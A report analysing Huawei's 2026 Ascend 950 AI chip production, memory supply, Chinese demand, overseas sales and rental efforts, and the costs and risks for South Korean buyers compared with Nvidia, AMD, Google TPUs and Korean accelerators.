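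Memory is in shorter supply than processor dies. Huawei describes the memory on both versions of the 950 as its own, but Tom's Hardware notes that the company has not disclosed how it makes the memory. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones, which the Chinese manufacturer CXMT produces in large quantities. A purported photograph of the chip supports this, because it shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM.

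The 950DT needs real HBM. CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, have only just begun to mass-produce it, and Huawei supplements their output with smuggled foreign memory. Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls on it took effect, but Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. Epoch AI assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so the last wafers that can go into chips finished in 2026 were started around the end of July. If capacity is growing steadily, CXMT was then starting about 20,000 wafers a month. Much of this year's expansion will therefore help only customers who receive chips in 2027. By then Huawei also plans to sell the 960DT. According to ServerNews, each 960DT has 288 GB of memory,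 as much as three of the 950DTs in Huawei's eight-chip server.

### How many chips Huawei will make in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would be enough for.

| Chip | Estimated units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
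| 950PR | 750,000 | Cheaper memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained from smugglers by the end of 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Half of the total, the figure for the 950PR, is a production target that Tom's Hardware reported and Epoch AI judged achievable with the memory available, so it is not a fully independent estimate. The smuggling estimate is the weakest part. The researchers inferred it from unusual revenue increases at two distributors of Samsung chips, and they call it highly speculative. They also assumed that every 950DT made this year has 96 GB of memory. If Huawei built the 144 GB version instead, the same HBM would be enough for only two-thirds as many chips.

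The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips this year. It is also consistent with the revenue forecast in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. For 1.5 million chips, $12 billion is $8,000 per chip, which is within the range of Chinese prices for the 950PR.

RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* relayed a September 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies (pieces of silicon) across the whole Ascend range. The second figure is similar to Epoch AI's later estimate, but it counts dies rather than chips. The 910C and the 950 each contain two dies, so the plan was for up to roughly 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's estimate.

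Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. It converts every chip into the number of H100s with the same arithmetic speed. At the extremes of the uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share reaches 6%.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping export controls and is much more pessimistic. It claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, since a hundred times Huawei's 880,000 is 88 million, almost four times what Nvidia is making this year. The claim is closer to Epoch AI's estimate for chips that use only Chinese HBM, which puts Nvidia nearly 200 times ahead in 2026.

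SMIC's capacity limits production of the 950PR, according to Tom's Hardware, which expects the 750,000 units to fall short of demand. The chip doesn't use HBM, so HBM supply doesn't limit it. Huawei could therefore spare single inference cards for a Korean buyer more easily than a SuperPoD.

### Demand in China

Chinese customers want more Ascend chips than Huawei can make. The price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%, and the 910C had sold out in China by late August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascend was outselling Nvidia in China, though Huawei acknowledges that reliable figures for Nvidia are hard to collect, ServerNews reported.

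A few customers could absorb much of the supply. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by ServerNews. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the chip's 2026 production. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a site that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it.

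Huawei is also filling its own data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the size of its site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units on the roofs to work out how much power the buildings could use. They used Huawei’s sales four months before each building opened to estimate which chips the company had installed.

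The estimate for Horinger was about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI sites in China, but even at the top of the range it would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

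Horinger will soon draw on the supply of 950 chips as well. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that a new building there will open in early 2028 with room for 100,000 950DT chips and about 76% of that capacity filled. The building would then hold about 76,000 chips, 38 times the rumoured Korean order of 2,000.

*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported on 21 September that Huawei had put its international plans on hold. In October, the Hungarian article *Huawei: Az Ascend AI-chipek már verik az Nvidiát* (HardverFokusz, 2026) reported that Huawei was keeping the chips mainly for China and planned hardly any exports. These reports undercut a December 2025 claim, relayed by TrendForce, that Huawei's foreign plans showed it had secured enough chips to export.

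The decision is hard to reconcile with Winston Jiang's reply in Seoul two months later that Ascend was "in sales". South Korea may be an exception, or Huawei Korea may be seeking orders to fill in 2027. Jiang could also have meant renting out capacity on machines elsewhere.

Huawei could supply a few Korean customers if it chose to. The rumoured order would take 0.6% of this year's estimated 950DT production, and a SuperPoD with 1,024 chips would take 0.3%. A full system with 8,192 chips would take 2.6%, which is a lot for one foreign customer during a shortage.

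Price is the main obstacle to a small order because Huawei would have to charge far less than Nvidia in South Korea, even though buyers in China are competing for the same chips. A discount would make sense for a first customer whose name would help Huawei win others, but much less sense for later customers.

The November 2026 US rule on remote access may make the shortage worse, because Chinese companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad will have more reason to buy Ascend. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese internet company Tencent, said the rule would hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up the development of domestic alternatives, according to ServerNews.

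### Earlier attempts to sell abroad

Huawei was offering Ascend chips abroad well before its Korean announcement. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said the country would install 3,000 of them by 2026. The government withdrew the statement the next day, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered small numbers of its Ascend 910B chips to potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand.

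The table lists the main publicly reported attempts.

| Date | Place | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Malaysia | Deputy minister announced 3,000 chips | Announcement, withdrawn |
| July 2025 | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand | Huawei proposed selling the 910B | Offer |
| December 2025 | South Korea | Huawei announced plans for the 950 | Offer |
| March 2026 | Barcelona | Huawei exhibited the Atlas 950 | Display |
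| June 2026 | Latin America | Huawei considered deploying Ascend | Intention |
| September 2026 | Malaysia | Government considered the 910C | Possible purchase, nothing signed |
| September 2026 | Egypt | Huawei explored the market | Intention |
| November 2026 | Shantou, China | 950DT cluster opened for foreign customers | Running system |
| 30 November 2026 | Overseas markets | Huawei Cloud began renting out Ascend 950 clusters | Service on sale |

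The entry for Egypt comes from The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). South Korea could still be the first foreign country to install an Ascend 950 system, but nobody has confirmed a delivery.

It is unclear how much of the Atlas 950 Huawei brought to Barcelona. Before the exhibition, TrendForce, citing Nikkei, said it would be the system's first showing outside China. But in July, *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (Li, 2026) reported that Huawei was about to display it publicly for the first time, in Shanghai. Huawei may have shown only a model or a few cabinets in Barcelona and the complete machine in Shanghai. In either case, Barcelona was a trade-fair display at least seven months before the planned commercial release.

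### Renting Ascend chips from abroad

Huawei can serve foreign customers without exporting chips. The cluster in Shantou, on China's southern coast, is next to a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables. Foreign customers send their data there, and the cluster returns the output of AI models, an arrangement known in China as "token export". ServerNews reports that Huawei developed the project with several other Chinese companies, and that one of them, Guangdong Tianyima, operates it.

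Huawei Cloud rents out whole clusters overseas. Its chief executive, Zhou Yuefeng, promised before the launch that the service would be fully available abroad, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为周跃峰：昇腾950智算集群将于9月30日启用*. IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026) reports strong demand from Southeast Asia and the United Arab Emirates.

None of these reports names South Korea as a market or gives the location of the machines. A Korean company may be able to rent an Ascend 950 cluster, but Huawei does not appear to have confirmed this publicly. Huawei Cloud does not appear to have a data-centre region in South Korea, so the company should assume that its data would leave the country unless the contract specified otherwise.

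Distance would not slow the service much. Shantou is about 1,900 kilometres from Seoul, and light takes about 19 milliseconds to make the round trip through glass fibre. Cable routes are longer than that, but the delay would still be small compared with the time users typically wait for a model's first token.

Renting also suits Huawei during a shortage. If foreign demand is weak, it can reassign the capacity to Chinese customers the same day, which it can't do with a SuperPoD installed at a Korean company. This may explain why Huawei opened the cloud service abroad only ten weeks after it reportedly shelved its foreign chip sales.

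### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final version of the list takes effect.

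The draft could affect a SuperPoD sale, but probably more through the expertise supplied with the machine than through the hardware. Chinese law generally treats exports of technology, such as designs, trade secrets and technical services, separately from exports of goods. Sixteen finished cabinets are goods, but if Huawei also taught Korean engineers its unpublished methods for running one job across 1,024 chips, it might be exporting a listed technology. That would depend on the exact wording of the entries on clusters.

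An exemption for technology that is already public would help Huawei. It should cover the open-source parts of CANN, which include much of what a customer needs to run ordinary models. Huawei's private tools for managing large clusters would not qualify. A Korean buyer of a few Atlas 350 cards would therefore have little to worry about, but a buyer of a SuperPoD should ask Huawei who would bear the cost if Beijing delayed or refused a licence for installation or support.

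The draft covers deploying restricted AI models in other countries, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Korean company that paid for the output of a model running in Shantou would probably fall within this exception. It is less clear whether renting a whole cluster would, since the customer controls the machines and might also receive technical help from Huawei's engineers.

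## What South Korean buyers can choose instead, and how they have responded

South Korean buyers have mostly responded to the shortage of AI chips by ordering more from Nvidia, adding some from AMD and trying Korean designs. No company, university or public body in the country appears to have said publicly that it wants the Ascend 950. Huawei sells other equipment to LG, Samsung and Kakao, but all three have gone elsewhere for AI chips. Its best prospect is probably a small company that sells AI services within South Korea, and even that company has safer choices.

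### Who buys AI chips in South Korea

The largest orders come from the state and a few business groups. In October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced that these buyers would add more than 260,000 of its GPUs. The science ministry planned to install about 50,000 at a new National AI Computing Center and at the cloud companies NHN Cloud, Kakao and Naver Cloud. Naver planned to buy another 60,000 for itself, and Samsung, SK and the carmaker Hyundai each planned to buy 50,000.

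A year later, few of the state's chips were in use and the companies had set few dates for theirs. ZDNet Korea's *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야* (2026) reports details that Choi Hyung-doo, an opposition legislator, obtained from the ministry. The companies announced plans for 210,000 chips, 81% of the total, on their own and made no commitment to the government. SK Telecom expects to start services in stages from 2029, Hyundai has yet to review its detailed plans, and Samsung will spread its purchases over several years.

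In October 2026 the ministry said it had secured about 35,000 of the state's 50,000 chips, but it counts a chip as secured when it signs the contract, and it counts each undelivered next-generation chip as more than one B200. Only 13,100 chips were running for researchers and companies, about 5% of the 260,000. The ministry began distributing those 13,100 in February 2026, roughly six months after the contract, so it had probably ordered them before Nvidia's announcement.

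안 (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"* that while Jensen Huang was briefly out of his post as Nvidia's chief executive in November, the company assured the ministry that it would still supply all 260,000 GPUs. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, expected the rest of the 35,000 by early 2027.

#### Waiting times and prices

The ministry's order for 2026 is the best public evidence of how long a Korean buyer waits for Nvidia chips. On 24 June the ministry signed agreements for 9,704 GPUs with Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group, which will install the chips and rent them out. By 8 October, 2,608 had arrived. Another 4,064 were due that month, and the last ones, including some of the new Vera Rubin chips, are due in February 2027. The longest wait is therefore about eight months for a customer that paid half the price in advance, and a small company might wait longer.

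The agreements are worth 2.08 trillion won, or about 214 million won (roughly $148,000) per GPU. That is nearly three times the price assumed for a B200 in the five-year example above, but it includes newer chips, installation and the cost of running the service. For 2027, the government has proposed spending 3.85 trillion won on 10,000 next-generation GPUs, or 385 million won each. If private buyers pay similar prices, Huawei has more room to undercut Nvidia than the example suggests.

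However, Huawei's cheaper chips are a poor choice where space and power are scarcer than money, because they need more of both to do the same work. ETNews' *[단독] 정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인* (2026) quotes an industry source who doubts that Korean data centres can make room for so many new chips by next year. On the power figures used in the five-year example, a company with 1 megawatt to spare could run about 460 B200s or about 570 of Huawei's 950DTs. On DeepSeek's workload, those 950DTs would do the work of only about 210 B200s.

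Public tenders have so far offered Huawei little. The ministry opened the 2026 tender to foreign companies for the first time (최, 2026, *'블랙웰' 넘어 '베라루빈'까지... 정부, 2조원 규모 GPU 인프라 강화사업 공고*). But all three winners were Korean, and their order included Vera Rubin chips from the start (최, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). Huawei does not appear to have bid, and no Korean public tender for Ascend chips is known.

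#### Smaller users

Most universities and small companies rent AI chips by the hour or apply for time on the state's machines, rather than buying large numbers of chips. Some of the renting is done through telecoms companies such as SK Telecom, which rents out a GPU cluster called Haein. The company's *SKT's Haein Gains Momentum as a Core Driver of Korea's AI Strategy* (2026) names the government's project to develop Korean AI models as one of the cluster's users. A distributor of Ascend systems therefore has to persuade a fairly small number of cloud and telecoms companies, which have to consider what their own customers will accept.

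These smaller users complain less about the number of chips in the country than about the cost of using them. *GPU 1만장 시대 열리지만…AI 기업들 "비용 부담은 여전* (메트로신문, 2026) reports that after the government chose its suppliers in June, Korean AI companies said affordable access mattered more to them than the purchase itself. Usage figures partly support them. Utilization of the state's first batch of chips was only 27% in March 2026 and 52% in September, and the ministry reassigned 2,232 chips that model developers had left unused. Some of the shortage comes from how the chips are distributed, which another supplier would not solve.

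A small developer can also build a strong model with few chips. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, describe Motif, a Korean start-up with fewer than 30 employees and access to 768 B200s. They estimate that it spent about $15 million on computing to develop Motif 3, which they rate as the best open model from outside China. A company like this would benefit from cheaper chips but has few engineers to spare for converting software.

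### AMD, Google and the Korean chip designers

AMD is the most direct substitute for Nvidia. In March 2026 it agreed to give Naver Cloud early access to its MI455X GPUs and to help adapt Naver's services to ROCm, AMD's equivalent of CUDA (AMD, 2026). Upstage, a Korean AI developer, plans to use the older MI355 for its language models and document-processing software, according to AMD. Both companies have found a second supplier for at least some of their work, which is what Huawei offers them, without having to worry about US export rules.

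AMD has a software weakness similar to Huawei's. DeepSeek V4 needed a month of software work on AMD chips, and a Korean customer with an unusual model of its own might have to wait longer for such work. But AMD's chips have much faster memory than any Ascend 950, so they can perform better with good software.

Google designs accelerators called tensor processing units (TPUs), which most customers rent through its cloud service. Renting avoids a large purchase and lets a company stop if the results disappoint, but it leaves the machines under Google's control. Kan and colleagues point out that neither TPUs nor Trainium, Amazon's equivalent, would give South Korea control over its own AI infrastructure. That control matters much more for a national AI project than for a shopping site that wants to translate product reviews.

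#### Rebellions and FuriosaAI

Rebellions and FuriosaAI are the best-known Korean designers of AI accelerators, and both concentrate on inference. FuriosaAI says its RNGD card has 48 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 1.5 TB/s and an FP8 speed of 0.512 petaflops. Huawei's Atlas 350 is about 57% faster at arithmetic and has more than twice as much memory, but its bandwidth is slightly lower. With the 40 GB model from the example above, the RNGD could generate up to 37 tokens per second for one user and the Atlas 350 up to 35. But the RNGD would have only 8 GB left for users' conversations, so it would serve fewer people at once.

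Rebellions' larger chip, REBEL-Quad, has 144 GB of memory, 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 2 petaflops of FP8 compute, which is close to Nvidia's H200. On paper, it is two and a half times as fast as the 950DT in Huawei's eight-chip server and has a fifth more memory bandwidth. If Rebellions can deliver it in quantity with good software, Huawei will have trouble presenting Ascend as the obvious second choice for inference in South Korea.

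Kan and colleagues judge that Rebellions and FuriosaAI are making some progress but remain behind Nvidia and AMD in software, availability and the number of chips in use. Both have Korean customers. SK Telecom, which owned a chip company that merged with Rebellions in 2024, uses Rebellions chips in some of its own AI services. LG's AI research arm tested FuriosaAI's RNGD chip for about seven months and chose it in July 2025 for servers that run LG's EXAONE models.

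The government is also helping to create demand for Korean NPUs. It plans to run AI assistants for civil servants on them and compare their speed and cost with those of GPUs, 한 (2026) reported in *[AI 고속도로] 공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도*. If the results are good, it could buy more. Nvidia and the science ministry are discussing how to connect Korean chips to Nvidia's systems through NVLink, the network inside Nvidia's racks. Customers could then add Korean chips to an Nvidia system for particular tasks instead of choosing between the two.

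The table compares the options for a Korean buyer in December 2026.

| Option | Availability | Software | Political and legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to eight months' wait on the state's latest order | CUDA, which most AI software supports first | Low |
| AMD | Agreements with Naver Cloud and Upstage | ROCm; new models may run slowly at first | Low |
| Google TPUs | Mostly by rental | Good support for common models; special code needs rewriting | Low, but Google controls the machines |
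| Rebellions, FuriosaAI | On sale, with far fewer chips in use than Nvidia | Each company's own tools, less mature than Nvidia's | Lowest, with state support |
| Ascend 950 | No confirmed delivery in South Korea; shortage in China | CANN; strong for DeepSeek's models, less proven for others | High, because BIS may treat buying or using the chip as a violation |

DeepSeek already serves large numbers of users with Huawei's Ascend chips and has published the software, while nobody has shown a Korean accelerator handling a comparable load. Huawei can also supply the network and storage for a large system. Tom's Hardware describes its arrival as a competitive threat to South Korea's chip start-ups. The threat is greatest with customers who want to run a very large Chinese model cheaply and do not mind where the hardware comes from.

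### How Korean companies have responded to Huawei

Neither of Huawei's reported distributors appears to have commented publicly on the Ascend plan. The closest statement dates from February 2023, when one of them, Hansol PNS, agreed to distribute Huawei's storage and network products. *한솔PNS IT서비스부문, 한국화웨이와 총판 계약 체결* (변, 2023) reported that Hansol PNS's chief executive, Kim Hyung-jun, praised Huawei's ability to supply good-value equipment reliably even when supply chains were very uncertain. That explains why Hansol PNS might want to sell more Huawei products. But the contract did not cover AI chips, and reliable supply would now be the hardest thing for Huawei to promise.

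Huawei's sales of storage equipment to LG and Samsung, and of batteries and power systems to Kakao, show that a large Korean company can buy from Huawei and still trade with the United States. They also give Huawei sales contacts at these companies.

They are poor evidence of demand for Ascend, though. A customer can usually replace one brand of storage system with another without rewriting its programs, while moving a model to an Ascend chip can take months of engineering. The legal position also differs, because BIS's 2025 guidance warns customers against buying or using fast Chinese AI chips but not Huawei's batteries or disk systems.

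Samsung, Kakao and LG have all dealt with Huawei for other products, but none has announced an Ascend purchase. Samsung plans to build a computing centre with more than 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, Kakao is one of the companies that agreed to host Nvidia GPUs for the government, and LG picked FuriosaAI for some of its inference. Any of them could still buy Ascend chips for another purpose.

Huawei has continued to promote the hardware, showing the Atlas 850E, its smaller SuperPoD, at the AI Festa fair in Seoul in October 2026. A Huawei employee there said customers had put more than 1,000 SuperPoDs of various kinds into commercial use. ZDNet Korea's *슈퍼팟 1천세트 깔았다…화웨이 ‘AI 풀스택’의 힘* (2026) describes the main example on the stand, a system that Ruijin Hospital in China uses to help identify 19 types of cancer. Huawei said 90 hospitals now use it. The example suits a country where hospitals are already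 Huawei customers, but a Korean hospital would probably want to speak to another Korean hospital.

The only specific sign of a sale is an unconfirmed rumour that a Korean cloud provider ordered 2,000 Ascend 950 chips. Some companies may be quietly testing Ascend cards, but the large buyers have been willing to announce deals with Nvidia and AMD.

A dispute in the state's AI model competition suggests that Chinese components can cause problems in publicly funded work. Kan and colleagues report that the government disqualified Naver because its entry used image and audio components from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The rule did not concern hardware, and it required contestants to train every part of their models themselves, so an American component would presumably have failed too. Still, a company that competes for state money by stressing its independence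 would take an unnecessary risk by training its next model on Huawei chips.

### What three kinds of buyer would gain and risk

#### An exporter with a large American business

Suppose a Korean electronics company needs the computing power of 1,000 B200s and earns 500 billion won a year from American customers. If it mostly uses that power to generate text and Huawei charges a quarter of Nvidia's price, the five-year example implies a total saving of about 17 billion won. That is a lot of money for a computing department, but the company earns about as much from its American customers in 12 days.

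A two-week interruption could therefore cost more than five years of cheaper computing saves. Even if the company never lost a legal case, an American customer might pause new orders while its lawyers looked into the matter, or an American supplier might ask for written assurances that took weeks to agree. Samsung, for example, has AMD as both a customer and a possible source of AI chips. AMD announced that Samsung signed a preliminary agreement in March 2026 to supply the memory for AMD's MI455X.

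Ascend makes little sense for this exporter at any realistic discount. A rival offer could still help it get a lower price from Nvidia. If the B200s cost 75 billion won, a 5% discount would save it 3.75 billion won. But an offer from AMD would put the same pressure on Nvidia without raising questions in Washington, and the exporter could actually accept it.

#### A university

Universities have more reason to be interested in Ascend. Their researchers could study how the chip works, teach students to program something other than CUDA, and publish the independent tests that Huawei's customers lack. Huawei already has contacts at universities. More than 7,000 people in South Korea have completed its Seeds for the Future training programme, according to Financial News. A Dongguk University professor praised the programme at the December 2025 press event. The professor's institution or research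 had a cooperation agreement with Huawei Korea.

For ordinary research, though, Huawei has to compete with free access to Nvidia chips. 최 (2026) reported in *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원⋯NIPA "내년 정식 사업 추진* that in October 2026 the government offered universities, research institutes and small companies the use of 480 B300s for 43 days, with 8 to 32 chips for each project. The B300 is about one and a half times as fast as the B200 at low precision. At the chips' theoretical FP4 speeds, a single Atlas 350 card would need about eight years to do as much arithmetic as the smallest grant allows.

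Free computing time runs out, and there was only enough for 15 to 60 projects. A laboratory could use its own card every day, and at the Chinese price one would cost about 10 to 14 million won. The legal risk depends on how the laboratory uses the card, because BIS's exemption for evaluation would not cover a department that tested it and then used it to analyse medical images. The laboratory might also lose research partners in the United States. A university could reasonably buy one card to test if it wants to understand Ascend, but if it only needs computing power, it would do better to apply to the government.

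#### A small domestic inference provider

If any Korean business took a risk on Huawei, it would probably be a small one that exports nothing, such as a company with 20 employees that runs AI models for Korean law firms and online shops. Hardware would be one of its biggest costs, and DeepSeek's published software would let it serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips without writing much software of its own.

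Suppose it needs the equivalent of eight B200s. In the favourable case from the five-year example, 17 of Huawei's 950DTs would do the same work and save about 137 million won over five years, or 27 million won a year. Losing one customer worth 27 million won in annual profit would cancel the saving. A law firm might well leave if it learned that its contracts passed through Huawei servers, and a cautious bank might refuse to finance the servers.

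Earlier delivery could be worth more to this company than a lower price. If each chip earned a tenth of the revenue DeepSeek reports for each of its own 950DTs, the 17 chips would bring in about 29 million won a month. Starting a month sooner would then bring in roughly as much as a year of hardware savings, before electricity and staff costs. A Huawei distributor with servers in a Korean warehouse could make a strong case to a customer facing an eight-month wait for Nvidia.

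There is no sign of such a warehouse, and Huawei cannot meet demand in China. To start quickly, the buyer could instead rent Nvidia chips from a Korean cloud provider while waiting for its own, or buy FuriosaAI cards for models small enough to fit on them. Renting costs more per hour, but the buyer could move to cheaper hardware later. It could also tell its customers exactly what hardware was processing their data.
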